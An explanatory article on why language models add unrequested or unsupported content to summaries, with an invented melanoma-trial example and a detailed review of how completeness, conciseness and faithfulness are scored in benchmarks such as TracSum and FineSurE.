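# Why language models write beyond their source material, and how completeness and conciseness trade off in summaries

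## What it means for a summary to go beyond its source

Automatic summarization is the use of a computer program to produce a short text that keeps the essential information of a longer one. People now use large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to summarize material such as news articles, meetings and clinical trials. The models are fairly good at including the important facts but less good at leaving out the rest. In *TracSum*, a benchmark of medical abstracts, Chu, Li and colleagues (2025) found that models generally did better on completeness than on conciseness.

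The surplus material in a summary is either accurate detail from the document that nobody asked for or content that does not come from the document at all. The phrase "beyond the source" can describe both, and much of the confusion about why models add such material comes from using it that way.

### How a language model writes a summary

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to each token that could come next, where a token is a word or piece of a word. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin's standard textbook, *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), the text is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. To write a summary, a program repeatedly picks a token using these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the longer text.

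The model starts from a prompt, which contains the instruction and the whole source document. Each new token depends on both and on everything the model has already written, so early choices affect later ones. For example, once a sentence contains "the patients received", a drug name becomes a likely continuation, even if the instruction had nothing to do with treatment.

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token across a vast body of text, and it picks up facts about the world. One of Jurafsky and Martin's examples is that Virginia Woolf wrote *A Room of One's Own*. Along with the prompt, what the model learned in pretraining affects the probability of every token it later produces. The model picks a token the same way whether the source or pretraining made that token likely, so the finished text doesn't show which words are based on the source.

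### Source, target and reference

The *source* is the text the model receives. The *target* is what the summary should cover, either the main points of the source or one requested aspect of it. Chu and colleagues took 500 abstracts of trials on melanoma, a skin cancer, and set seven targets for each: aims, intervention, outcomes, participants, medicine, duration and side effects. If an abstract doesn't mention an aspect, the right answer is "Unknown". In *TofuEval*, Tang, Shalyminov and colleagues (2024) similarly requested summaries of a single topic within a broadcast interview or city council meeting. Whether a sentence about side effects belongs in a summary depends on the target.

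A *reference summary* is the summary researchers use as the standard. Chu and colleagues drafted theirs with a language model, Mistral Large. Two annotators scored each draft, and the team then revised the 741 of 3,500 that scored low or on which the annotators disagreed. References can also contain surplus. In XSum, a dataset of BBC articles, the reference is the journalist's introductory sentence. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, examined 500 of these sentences and found that 76.9% contained something the article did not support. A mismatch between a summary and its reference is usually a sign of surplus in the summary, but sometimes the surplus is in the reference.

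To compare a summary with its source, researchers split both into *atomic claims*, short statements of a single fact. A *key fact* is an atomic claim that a good summary of the source should include. In *FineSurE*, an automatic method for grading summaries, Song, Su and colleagues (2024) limit a key fact to one piece of information involving at most two or three entities. They consider people best suited to write the list of key facts, because priorities differ between fields such as medicine and sales, but use a language model when no human list exists.

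The main measures of a summary build on these units:

- *Completeness* is the share of key facts or reference claims that the summary contains.
- *Conciseness* is the share of the summary that carries key facts or reference claims.
- *Faithfulness* is the degree to which the source supports what is in the summary.

Conciseness is the share of a summary's sentences that carry a key fact, not the summary's length. A long summary can therefore be fully concise, while a ten-word summary of the wrong subject has no conciseness. A summary can also score differently on completeness, conciseness and factual accuracy. In an example from Song and colleagues, a three-sentence summary covers three of four key facts, and two of its sentences carry key facts, but only one sentence is factually correct.

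### An invented example

The example below is invented, except that its three reference claims match an entry in the TracSum data. A model receives the abstract of a melanoma trial and an instruction to summarize the participants only. The reference contains three claims:

- The study included 533 patients.
- The patients had received no earlier treatment.
- They had unresectable stage III–IV melanoma, which is advanced disease that surgeons cannot fully remove.

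The abstract also names the drugs in the trial, nivolumab and ipilimumab. It gives no ages. The model writes:

> The trial enrolled 533 previously untreated patients with unresectable stage III–IV melanoma. They received nivolumab plus ipilimumab, and their average age was 61.

The summary is complete because it includes all three reference claims. It also includes two claims that don't belong. The abstract supports the claim about the drugs, but the request was for information about the participants. The other claim gives the participants' average age, which is not in the abstract.

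Whether a checker notices an addition depends on which text they check the summary against. Someone who uses the abstract will flag the age but not the drugs, and someone who has only the request will do the reverse. Comparing the summary with the reference flags both but does not distinguish between them.

### Four kinds of content

A summary can contain four kinds of claims: those the source supports and the target requires, those the source supports but the target doesn't require, unsupported claims that are true, and unsupported claims that are false.

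On-target content is supported by the source and belongs to the target, like the 533 patients. Content counts as supported if it paraphrases the source or can be inferred from it. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes an article on the award of the 2021 athletics world championships, which mentions that Osaka, the 2007 host, "was also awarded without a bidding process". A summary may add that the 2021 award was not the first made without bidding, even though the article only implies this.

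Off-target content, such as the drugs in the example, is also supported by the source but falls outside what the summary is meant to cover. In a general summary, deciding what is off-target means judging what is important. The boundary is clearer in a summary of one aspect, so such summaries are a good place to look for off-target content.

Some of the content that summaries add to their sources is true. Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, found a summary that used "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker" where the article had only "Mr Juncker". Both the title and the first name were correct, and readers might well find them useful.

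The remaining kind is content that is false and absent from the source, or that the source contradicts. Ding and colleagues quote a summary in which the fighter Conor McGregor makes the eighth defense of a title, when in the article the defense was his opponent's. A contradiction counts as a fault even when the summary is true. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) points out that "water is odorless" is an unfaithful summary of a passage stating that water has a smell. Faithfulness is agreement with the source and factuality is agreement with the world, so a sentence can have either one without the other. *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) also draws this distinction.

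The abstract doesn't contain enough information to tell whether the average age of 61 is correct, so somebody would have to look it up in the full trial report.

Whether a statement in a summary counts as supported or as a true addition also depends on what the reader already knows. One of the articles that Ding and colleagues used reports that the golfer Jack Nicklaus became the youngest person to wear a green jacket in 1963. The summary describes him as the youngest winner of the Masters Tournament. Readers who follow golf will recognize these as the same claim, but others would have to look up the second. Ding and colleagues label such sentences "Out-Dependent", meaning that the source implies them only when combined with outside knowledge.

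They then labeled 2,044 sentences from 412 summaries by several models. The source supported 74% of the sentences, about 9% were Out-Dependent, and about 15% were fabricated or contradicted the source. For GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model at the time, 6% were fabricated or contradictory. Another 16% were in a "not sure" group, which across all models consisted mostly of Out-Dependent sentences. A grader who treated every departure from the source as an error would fault 22% of GPT-5's sentences instead of 6%. These rates are probably higher than in everyday use, because the passages came from FaithBench, which Bao and colleagues had built from cases that were hard for automatic detectors. However, the models added material despite an explicit instruction to stick solely to the text of the passage.

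### Intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination

Researchers usually call unsupported content *hallucination*. Maynez and colleagues described a hallucination as intrinsic when the summary misrepresents material in the source, and as extrinsic when it adds information that a reader could not infer from the source. Their example is an article about the race for mayor of London. One system wrote "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan", an intrinsic hallucination that combined a name and an office from the article into a claim the article did not confirm. Another added the year 2016, which was correct but still an extrinsic hallucination because it was not in the article.

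Extrinsic hallucinations can therefore be true or false, and early studies found very different proportions of each. Maynez and colleagues found that over 90% were wrong. A year later, Cao and colleagues examined 2,838 names, dates, numbers and other entities in summaries by BART, a model from the same period, and found 441 correct additions and 421 that were wrong or that they could not confirm. The two results are hard to compare because Maynez and colleagues judged each one-sentence summary as a whole, so a single wrong name made it false, while Cao and colleagues judged each entity separately. We can't infer from either result how often current models are wrong.

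The table sets the older labels beside the four kinds of content.

| Kind of content | Does the source support it? | In the invented example | Older label |
|---|---|---|---|
| On target | Yes | 533 untreated patients with advanced melanoma | None |
| In the source, off target | Yes | The drugs | None |
| Absent from the source, true | No | The average age, if the full trial report confirms it | Extrinsic |
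| Absent and false, or contradicted | No | The average age, if it is wrong | Extrinsic for new material, intrinsic for distorted source material |

The older scheme has no category for off-target content. The drugs are not a hallucination of either type, so a study that counts only hallucinations will miss them.

The meanings of "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" have also drifted. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) defines intrinsic hallucination as output that contradicts the source and extrinsic hallucination as output that the source can neither support nor contradict. These definitions differ slightly from the original ones, since a summary can scramble material from the source into a claim that the source does not contradict.

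Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) changed the definitions more in *HalluLens*. They use "extrinsic" for output that is inconsistent with the model's training data and "intrinsic" for output that is inconsistent with the input, which includes anything the input does not support. Suppose the model had picked up the average age of 61 from the full trial report during pretraining. Maynez and colleagues would call it an extrinsic hallucination, but under the newer definitions it is intrinsic. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) cautions that comparing performance across hallucination benchmarks "partly compares definitions rather than methods". The plainer terms "unsupported" and "off-target" avoid this problem because each names what is missing.

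### One phrase, two faults

The summary in the example would make a good impression on most readers. It covers everything they asked for, and its two extra details look as carefully reported as the rest. Its conciseness is lower because only three of its five claims match the reference, but that figure would be the same whether both extra claims were accurate or both were made up. Published scores have this problem too. Chu and colleagues had annotators rate a summary's conciseness by whether it included "any irrelevant or erroneous information", so a single rating covers both irrelevant details, such as a drug nobody asked about, and made-up ones, such as an age that was never reported.

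Tang and colleagues had professional linguists judge relevance, completeness and factual consistency separately for 1,479 summaries of interviews and council meetings, written by five models from 2023. About a quarter of the requested topics were marginal, meaning the conversation touched on them only lightly. On the main topics, an average of 17.5% of sentences in the interview summaries and 14.4% in the council meeting summaries contained a factual inconsistency. On the marginal topics, the average was 27.8% for both.

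When material was scarce, most models filled the gap with information from outside the conversation. GPT-3.5-Turbo did this far less. It often wrote about something off the topic instead, and occasionally stated that the document did not discuss the topic. An instruction to use only the source would forbid outside information, but it would still allow a model to fill the space with other parts of the conversation.

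## How completeness and conciseness are scored

To score completeness and conciseness, researchers split the summary and the standard it is compared with into atomic claims, then count how many claims in each text also appear in the other. Each step involves a choice, and two reasonable choices can give the same summary very different scores.

### From shared words to shared claims

The two measures come from research on search engines. Recall is the share of relevant documents that a search finds, and precision is the share of its results that are relevant. A summary is a little like a search for the important facts in a text, so completeness is a form of recall and conciseness a form of precision.

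Early automatic measures compared words. ROUGE, which Chin-Yew Lin introduced in 2004, counts the words or word sequences that a summary shares with a reference summary. This is easy to compute, but a summary can share most of its words with the reference and still get the facts wrong, or state the same facts in other words and score low. Song and colleagues tested ROUGE on REALSumm, a 2020 collection of 2,500 news summaries in which people had marked the key facts in each summary. The single-word version of ROUGE correlated at 0.48 with the human scores for completeness and 0.39 with those for conciseness, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

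Later methods compare claims instead. Chu and colleagues based TracSum's scoring on DocLens, a 2024 method for evaluating medical text. DocLens splits a reference into claims and checks whether the summary contains each one. They also drew on a 2023 study of language models that cite their sources.

### Splitting a text into claims

A language model usually splits the summaries into claims. Chu and colleagues used Mistral Large. In *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) used DeepSeek-V3.2 to split 50,400 summaries into about 1.1 million claims. Their benchmark, OmniCSEval, covers 1,800 conversations, from chats between friends to doctors' appointments and long meetings. Three other models checked every claim against its summary, and a majority rejected only 0.22% of the claims, so splitting rarely adds anything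 false.

Deciding how finely to split the text into claims is harder. One summary of a medical appointment has a sentence that names six laboratory tests and adds that some require fasting. DeepSeek split this sentence into eight claims. It also split "No vaccines/shots today" into separate claims about vaccines and shots, which mean practically the same thing.

If the reference mentions no tests, a score based on claim counts treats the sentence about them as eight surplus claims, but would treat "the doctor ordered some tests" as only one. This is reasonable insofar as the longer version gives the reader more to read. But it also means that a conciseness score depends partly on which model split the text into claims.

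### TracSum's four formulas

The next step is to decide which claims match. An entailment model receives two texts and outputs 1 if the first implies the second and 0 otherwise. Chu and colleagues used one called TRUE. An LLM judge can also compare the claims by following written instructions.

The order of the two texts matters because the first can imply the second without the second implying the first. For example, "The trial enrolled 533 untreated patients" implies "the trial enrolled patients", but not vice versa. To score completeness, the model takes the whole summary as the first text and tests whether the summary implies each claim in the reference. To score conciseness, the model takes the whole reference as the first text and tests whether the reference implies each claim in the summary.

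TracSum also scores citations, because the task requires a model to list the abstract sentences its summary is based on. A citation is correct if the reference cites the same sentence and that sentence supports the summary on its own. Earlier methods accepted groups of sentences that together supported the text.

| Score | Count | Divide by |
|---|---|---|
| Claim recall | Reference claims that the summary implies | All claims in the reference |
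| Claim precision | Summary claims that the reference implies | All claims in the summary |
| Citation recall | Correct citations | All citations in the reference |
| Citation precision | Correct citations | All citations in the summary |

The two recall scores measure completeness and the two precision scores measure conciseness. Chu and colleagues also combine each recall score with its matching precision score into an F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, which is 2 × recall × precision ÷ (recall + precision).

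In one TracSum entry, the reference cites sentences 1 and 5 of the abstract, and a system cites sentences 1, 3 and 5. If sentences 1 and 5 both support the system's summary, its citation recall is 2/2 and its citation precision is 2/3. The extra citation helps locate the source of any off-target material, which may have come from sentence 3. The published pseudocode for these scores omits the condition that the reference must cite the same sentence. Anyone who followed it literally could get a citation recall of 3/2 for this entry, so the formulas are a safer guide for reproducing the scores.

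### Key facts and whole sentences

Unlike TracSum, Song and colleagues' FineSurE compares a summary with a list of key facts and measures conciseness in sentences. An LLM judge receives the key facts and the summary, with the sentences numbered. For each key fact, the judge decides whether the summary implies it and, if so, lists every sentence that expresses it. Completeness is the share of key facts with at least one matching sentence, and conciseness is the share of sentences that match at least one key fact.

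The judge scores faithfulness in a separate step by comparing each summary sentence with the source. It labels the sentence as free of errors or assigns it one of eight kinds of error, such as a wrong name or information from outside the source. The score is the share of sentences without an error.

The main alternative is to have an LLM judge read the source and the summary and give a rating from 1 to 5. Song and colleagues show that these ratings can be much too low. In a summary of a news story about a murder, people found eight of the ten key facts and FineSurE found seven, but G-Eval, a method that uses ratings, gave the summary 2 out of 5. Ratings also vary more from run to run. Over three runs, agreement on conciseness was 0.91 for FineSurE and 0.76 for G-Eval, on a scale where 1 means identical scores.

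Zhou and colleagues score completeness and conciseness almost as FineSurE does, except that their judge picks only the single best sentence for each key fact. If two sentences repeat the same fact and contain no other key fact, only one of them can match, and conciseness falls. In FineSurE both would match, so a model could repeat itself without penalty. The stricter rule also has a drawback, because it credits only one sentence when a key fact is spread over two.

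### The invented example, scored

The summary in the previous section's example was supposed to describe the participants of a melanoma trial. Its five claims compare with the reference and the abstract as follows.

| Claim in the summary | Does the reference imply it? | Does the abstract support it? |
|---|---|---|
| The trial enrolled 533 patients | Yes | Yes |
| They had no earlier treatment | Yes | Yes |
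| They had unresectable stage III–IV melanoma | Yes | Yes |
| They received nivolumab plus ipilimumab | No | Yes |
| Their average age was 61 | No | No |

The summary implies all three reference claims, so claim recall is 3/3, or 100%. The reference implies three of the summary's five claims, so claim precision is 3/5, or 60%. The F1 score is 75%. The abstract supports four of the summary's five claims, or 80%.

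Claim precision would be 60% whether the two extra claims were both true details from the abstract or both invented. To tell these cases apart, researchers also have to check the claims against the source, which would support 100% of them in the first case and 60% in the second. Claims that pass only the source check are off target, provided that the reference is complete, and claims that fail both checks are unsupported.

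The proviso matters because TracSum's references are short, averaging 28 tokens. Suppose the abstract did give an average age of 61 and the reference left it out. The age would be accurate and relevant, since it describes the participants, but it would still count against the summary. Some of the content that lowers a precision score should arguably have been in the reference.

Scores based on sentences behave differently. With the three reference claims as key facts, the first sentence of the summary carries all three and the second carries none, so conciseness is 1/2, or 50%. Now suppose the model had arranged the same five claims like this:

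> The trial enrolled 533 patients with unresectable stage III–IV melanoma. They had received no earlier treatment, their average age was 61, and they received nivolumab plus ipilimumab.

Each sentence now contains a key fact, so conciseness is 2/2, or 100%. If the same claims were written as five short sentences, conciseness would be 3/5. All three versions contain the same information, and claim precision stays at 60%.

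Long sentences can therefore inflate a sentence-based conciseness score. A model that packs several details into each sentence needs only one key fact per sentence to score 100%. The sentence about laboratory tests, which makes eight claims, would count as fully concise if just one of the tests were on the list of key facts. The score is good at finding whole sentences that an editor could delete, but it misses unnecessary clauses inside useful sentences. This limits its value for studying off-target content, which often appears as an extra clause. When two models write sentences of different lengths, the difference between their conciseness scores partly reflects style.

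### How well automatic matching agrees with people

Chu and colleagues tested their scoring on ten abstracts. A human annotator scored one system's output by hand using the same procedure, and the team compared the results with those of three automatic judges. Averaged over the four scores, the correlation with the annotator was 0.61 for TRUE, 0.71 for Mistral Large and 0.80 for GPT-4o. TRUE agreed with the annotator less on claims than on citations. The test was small, and TracSum's main reported results rely on TRUE, which had the lowest correlation of the three.

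The judges' averages are closer than the correlations suggest. Mean claim precision on the ten abstracts was 68.6% when scored by the annotator, 65.7% by TRUE, 67.0% by GPT-4o and 70.1% by Mistral Large. Errors in different directions partly cancel out, so an average over many summaries is more trustworthy than the score of any one. Even so, the average varied by more than four points depending on the judge, so a gap of that size between two models should be interpreted cautiously.

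Abbreviations caused some of the errors. In one reference, 27 participants were in the radiation therapy group, and a system wrote that 27 were in the "RT group". GPT-4o counted this as a match, but TRUE and Mistral Large did not. Another version of the system wrote "radiation therapy (RT)", and claim recall as measured by TRUE rose from 2/4 to 3/4, although the summary contained no new fact.

TRUE and the annotator also disagreed about a summary of the trial behind the invented example. The reference contains the three claims about the 533 patients. The system's output contains two matching claims and a third, "533 patients received nivolumab plus ipilimumab". TRUE rejected the third claim and scored the summary 66.7%. The annotator accepted it because the reference mentions 533 patients, and scored the summary 100%. Chu and colleagues present this as a matching error in claim recall.

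Whether the annotator is right depends on which metric the example illustrates. Claim recall tests whether the output implies that the study included 533 patients. It does, so the annotator is right. But the arrows in the published example run from the reference to the output, which is the direction for claim precision. The reference doesn't mention the drugs, so it doesn't imply the third claim, and TRUE was right to reject it. The underlying problem is that the claim isn't atomic, because it joins a number from the reference to an off-target detail about treatment. By accepting the whole claim, the annotator gave full marks to a summary that includes surplus detail.

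In most tests, automatic judges are worse at scoring conciseness than completeness. With GPT-4 as the judge and key facts written by people, FineSurE's correlation with human scores on REALSumm was 0.69 for completeness and 0.51 for conciseness. It did much better at ranking the 25 summarization systems by their average scores, with correlations of 0.95 for completeness and 0.88 for conciseness. One likely reason for the gap is that a judge scoring completeness only has to find a key fact somewhere in the summary, while a judge scoring conciseness has to identify the sentence that contains it. News summaries also have few sentences, so one mistake can change the conciseness score a lot.

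In *UniSumEval*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2024) found a similar gap when they compared GPT-4's ratings with human labels they had collected for 2,025 summaries in nine domains. With a prompt written for the purpose, the correlation for completeness was between 0.56 and 0.68 in eight of the nine domains. The correlation for conciseness was at most 0.49 in any domain, and was 0.11 for news. The prompt told GPT-4 to look for "unnecessary elaboration" but didn't include a list of key facts, so GPT-4 had to rate conciseness using its own criteria for what was necessary, which often differed from the list behind the human scores.

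Judges still track conciseness less well than completeness, but the gap has narrowed. *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested four judges on summaries in English and Chinese and found this gap for all four in both languages. For GPT-4o in English, the correlations were 0.74 for completeness and 0.60 for conciseness.

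Newer judges make few mistakes in the matching step. Zhou and colleagues compared DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-4o with the majority view of three graduate students on 120 summaries. On matching key facts to sentences, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.96 and GPT-4o 0.94 on a measure that gives equal weight to matches and non-matches. Checking claims against the original conversation was harder, with balanced accuracies of 0.87 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 0.77 for GPT-4o, where guessing would give 0.5. This makes sense, since a summary is a few sentences long and a conversation in this benchmark can run to 32,000 tokens.

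Small entailment models can do much worse on this second task. *SAUCE* (Sung, Kandula and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for scoring summaries of telephone calls, tested one such model, DeBERTa-v3, on statements people had labeled as supported or unsupported by a conversation. With the paper's settings, the model correctly classified about 92% of the supported statements but only 40% of the unsupported ones. In one call, a speaker says that another man plays on the television series *Murphy Brown*, and the model accepted the statement that the speaker himself does. A stricter threshold raised accuracy on unsupported statements to 61% but lowered it to 85% on supported ones. Some of the human labels were doubtful, so the true error rate is uncertain, but a checker with this bias will make summaries look more faithful than they are.

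### When the human labels lean on models

All of these tests use human judgments as the standard, but people also disagree about what matches. In UniSumEval, three annotators judged whether each sentence of a summary carried each key fact. Their agreement averaged 0.58 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Agreement was 0.80 for short how-to texts and 0.41 for medical literature, the domain closest to TracSum's.

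Later studies report higher agreement on the same task. Min and colleagues report 0.79, and Zhou and colleagues report 0.86 on a similar scale. Both gave their annotators more help. Min and colleagues showed them a language model's answer and reasoning. Zhou and colleagues highlighted the most similar sentences and, in difficult cases, let annotators look up the verdicts of at least three models before deciding.

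This kind of help can make annotators agree without making them accurate. Lee and colleagues had shown annotators a single model's answer for a different task, checking sentences against the source, and agreement rose from 0.28 to 0.63 in one of their tests. Min and colleagues later had two specialists relabel 624 of the UniSumEval sentences. The original labels had a balanced accuracy of 80% against the specialists' labels, and 95% of the mistaken labels matched the model's answer. When Min and colleagues instead showed annotators one model's argument that a sentence was faithful and another's argument that it was not, balanced accuracy reached 93%. High agreement between a judge and human annotators is therefore weaker evidence when the annotators saw a model's answer first.

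### Scores that leave conciseness out

Some recent methods measure only what a summary omits. *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (Dejl, Barry and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways to find missing information. The first splits texts into claims and uses an entailment model, as TracSum does. The second turns the sources into questions and answers and compares the answers that different texts give. The third simply has a language model read everything and list what is missing. It was surprisingly effective, but less robust and harder to interpret than the others. Counting claims lets anyone who doubts a score look up the claims behind it.

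SAUCE, from Sung and colleagues, scores completeness without a reference summary. GPT-4o lists the 20 most important facts in a conversation, and it does this five times because the list changes from run to run. SAUCE pools the five lists, so a fact that appears in every list counts five times as much as one that appears once. The completeness score is the share of this pool that the summary implies. SAUCE also scores faithfulness, but not conciseness.

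Such a scheme does not penalize off-target content. The invented summary would get full marks for completeness, assuming the same three key facts, and would lose marks on faithfulness only for the age. Removing the drugs would leave completeness unchanged and lower faithfulness from 4/5 to 3/4, because the summary would have one fewer supported claim. A developer choosing between models on these two scores would have no reason to prefer the one that kept to the subject, and might well choose the one that wrote more.

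### Who decides what matters

A conciseness score needs a list of what belongs in the summary, and the result depends on who wrote the list. When Song and colleagues replaced human-written key facts with facts GPT-4 extracted from reference summaries, the correlation between FineSurE's scores and human scores fell from 0.69 to 0.57 for completeness and from 0.51 to 0.44 for conciseness.

Many benchmarks now combine models and people. Lee and colleagues had GPT-4 propose key facts for each text, discarded those that most of three other models rejected, and gave the remaining 2,673 to human annotators, who removed only 164. The annotators' agreement was 0.88 on a measure designed for cases where nearly all the answers are the same. But approving or rejecting proposals is easier than choosing the important facts from scratch, and the annotators would never have seen a fact that every model overlooked.

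Zhou and colleagues relied on people even less. Gemini 3 Pro extracted key facts from each conversation and then reviewed its own list. The facts it kept went straight into the benchmark. Four of the researchers judged the 4,759 facts it rejected and restored 1,659 of them, about a third. Of the 27,631 key facts in the final benchmark, 94% were included without a human decision.

The researchers agreed moderately on those doubtful facts. Cohen's kappa, which is also 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.60 overall and ranged from 0.45 for customer service to 0.67 for healthcare. Agreement over the whole list would probably be higher, because these were the hard cases. However, the researchers also saw the model's reasons for each rejection, which may have made their answers more alike. There were between two and three doubtful facts per conversation, compared with about 15 facts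 in the final list. If a doubtful fact is left off the list, any sentence that contains only that fact counts as surplus instead of useful content.

Another result from the same benchmark suggests even more strongly that scores depend on the list of key facts. Zhou and colleagues scored the human-written reference summaries from their source datasets as if a model had written them. These summaries contained 39% of the key facts, and 65% of their sentences contained at least one. Both figures were lower than those of the weakest of the 28 models in the study. For meetings, the reference summaries contained only 15% of the key facts.

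Zhou and colleagues conclude that such references are no longer a good standard. This is hard to dispute for completeness scores, because a few sentences about a long meeting cannot hold 20 facts. But the conciseness figure may also reflect a difference between what the writers thought was important and what Gemini listed, since about a third of the sentences that people wrote contained nothing on the list. If the references had been the standard, much of what the models wrote would have seemed surplus instead.

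One way to reduce the disagreement is to decide in advance what kinds of facts count. Min and colleagues did this for six domains in their benchmark, MSumBench, by studying human-written summaries and drawing up about five to seven categories of essential information for each domain. The categories include prices and times for hotel and train bookings, and research findings, experiments and treatments for medical literature. GPT-4o extracted candidate facts and dropped any that fitted no category, and three models voted on the rest. For 150 documents, two specialists compared the resulting lists with lists made by UniSumEval's general method. They preferred the new lists 75% of the time, but agreed with each other only moderately (kappa = 0.48).

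Categories for a whole domain still don't suit every reader. Min and colleagues acknowledge that one summary of a medical paper might focus on clinical treatments and another on epidemiological data. Their medical categories also don't separately cover participants or side effects, which are two of the seven aspects in TracSum. A sentence about side effects could therefore count as unnecessary in their benchmark even though TracSum might ask for a summary of exactly that.

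## Does seeing the whole document cause the extra content?

Most off-target content depends on the model having seen more than it needed. For example, a model summarizing a trial's participants could hardly name the drugs if it had never seen their names, except from memory or by guessing. This doesn't show that seeing the whole document causes the extra content. Chu and colleagues suggested that it might, but their own experiments better fit the explanation that models are poor at selecting the sentences relevant to the request.

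### The TracSum results

The abstracts in TracSum average 320 tokens and about ten sentences. A typical reference summary draws on fewer than two of those sentences, so more than four-fifths of the abstract is usually irrelevant to the request. Chu and colleagues used 400 of the 500 abstracts for training and the other 100 for testing, which gave 700 test items because each abstract has seven aspects.

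The team tested eight models. Each prompt contained the abstract with its sentences numbered, an instruction to summarize one aspect, and two worked examples, one with the answer "Unknown".

| Model | Claim recall | Claim precision | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.2 | 63.6 | 62.5 | 54.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 74.7 | 71.3 | 77.9 | 67.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 59.1 | 55.5 | 59.5 | 48.4 |
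| Mistral-8x7B | 61.1 | 58.9 | 62.1 | 58.4 |
| Gemma3-12B | 62.8 | 58.3 | 66.0 | 55.3 |
| Gemma3-27B | 64.6 | 57.7 | 66.4 | 59.6 |
| GPT-4o | 74.0 | 66.2 | 78.2 | 63.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 67.8 | 67.6 | 76.0 | 68.4 |

Seven of the eight models, all but Llama-3.1-8B, scored higher on claim recall, which measures completeness, than on claim precision, which measures conciseness. The gap ranged from 0.2 points for GPT-4o-mini to 7.8 for GPT-4o. All eight scored higher on citation recall than on citation precision, by nine points on average.

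Citation recall and precision count the same correct citations, so recall is higher than precision whenever a model cites more sentences than the reference does. Similarly, a summary that makes more claims than the reference will usually have higher claim recall than precision. The finding that these models were more complete than concise therefore mostly means that they wrote more than the short references. With longer references, the gap might have closed or reversed, and Zhou and colleagues found the opposite pattern in their conversation benchmark.

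The claim gaps are also small compared with the uncertainty in the scoring. On the ten abstracts that a human annotator scored, one of the team's own systems had a gap of 12.5 points according to both the annotator's scores and those from the entailment model TRUE. The gap was 13.2 points when GPT-4o was the judge and 5.5 when Mistral Large was. Recall was higher in all four sets of scores, but a seven-point difference between judges could erase most of the gaps in the table. The citation gaps are larger and more consistent, so they are better evidence that the models drew on too much of the abstract.

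### The full-context explanation

Chu and colleagues wrote that the pattern "may be due to full context visibility during generation", which could lead models to include content only loosely related to the requested aspect. They did not develop this suggestion further.

The implied mechanism follows from how models pick tokens. Each choice depends on the whole prompt, so naming a drug in the abstract makes the model more likely to mention it, even in a summary of the participants.

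If the model adds extra content because it can see the off-target sentences, hiding them should raise precision and showing them again should lower it, even if the model knows which sentences are relevant. If the model instead has trouble selecting the relevant sentences, pointing them out should raise precision while the whole abstract stays visible.

Visibility can only explain off-target content, whichever prediction holds. It can't explain an average age that appears nowhere in the abstract.

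### Four versions of one model

Chu and colleagues built four summarizers to study when a system should look for its supporting sentences. They fine-tuned all four from Llama-3.1-8B on the 400 training abstracts. The summarizers differ in the text the model had when it wrote, so comparing them also tests whether access to the whole document causes the extra content.

In the first version, one copy of the model reads the abstract a sentence at a time and decides whether each sentence is relevant to the requested aspect. A second copy sees only the selected sentences and writes the summary from them. The second version is the same except that the second copy also receives the whole abstract. Its instructions are to base the summary solely on the selected sentences and to use the abstract only for reference.

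The other two versions give the writer the whole abstract with nothing marked. In one, a single model produces the summary and its citations together. In the other, a model writes the summary first, and a separate model then looks for the sentences that support it.

| Version | What the writer saw | Claim recall | Claim precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select, then write | Selected sentences only | 67.1 | 68.4 |
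| Select, then write with the abstract | Selected sentences and the whole abstract | 79.8 | 67.2 |
| Write and cite together | The whole abstract | 80.1 | 64.1 |
| Write, then find sources | The whole abstract | 81.2 | 58.1 |

Giving the writer the whole abstract as well as the selected sentences lowered precision by 1.2 points and raised recall by 12.7 points. If seeing the whole abstract were enough to cause the extra content, precision should have fallen much further, because the abstract included every off-target sentence that the selector had removed.

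The last three versions were all given the whole abstract, yet their precision ranged from 58.1 to 67.2, so something other than visibility must explain the nine-point gap. The obvious candidate is how much help each version had choosing what to include. Precision was highest for the version with the marked sentences, lower for the version trained to cite as well as write, and lowest for the version trained only to write.

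Those two differ by six points even though they had the same input. The prompt for the combined version puts the summary before the citations, so the model can't have used its citations as a plan. Perhaps practice at citing supporting sentences taught it to pay more attention to which sentences belonged.

The main results support the same conclusion. Llama-3.1-70B, which saw every abstract in full and had no special training, had the highest claim precision of any system in the study, at 71.3. The version that saw only selected sentences reached 68.4, so almost a third of its claims still didn't match the reference. Hiding most of the abstract clearly doesn't remove the extra content. Some of what remains probably comes from sentences the selector chose wrongly, and some from extra details inside sentences it chose correctly.

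Results for the seven aspects show both problems. The figures below are for the version with selected sentences and the whole abstract.

| Aspect | Claim precision | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | 81.4 | 93.2 |
| Participants | 80.2 | 84.2 |
| Medicine | 75.1 | 73.3 |
| Aims | 71.8 | 89.8 |
| Side effects | 62.2 | 86.8 |
| Intervention | 51.0 | 47.6 |
| Outcomes | 48.7 | 50.1 |

The writer could see the whole abstract for every aspect, but precision varied by more than 30 points. It was lowest for interventions and outcomes, where about half the citations were also wrong. The references for these two aspects cite the most sentences, between two and three on average. Chu and colleagues suggest that having many relevant sentences makes exact extraction harder. Duration was easier partly because the right answer was "Unknown" for 69% of its test items.

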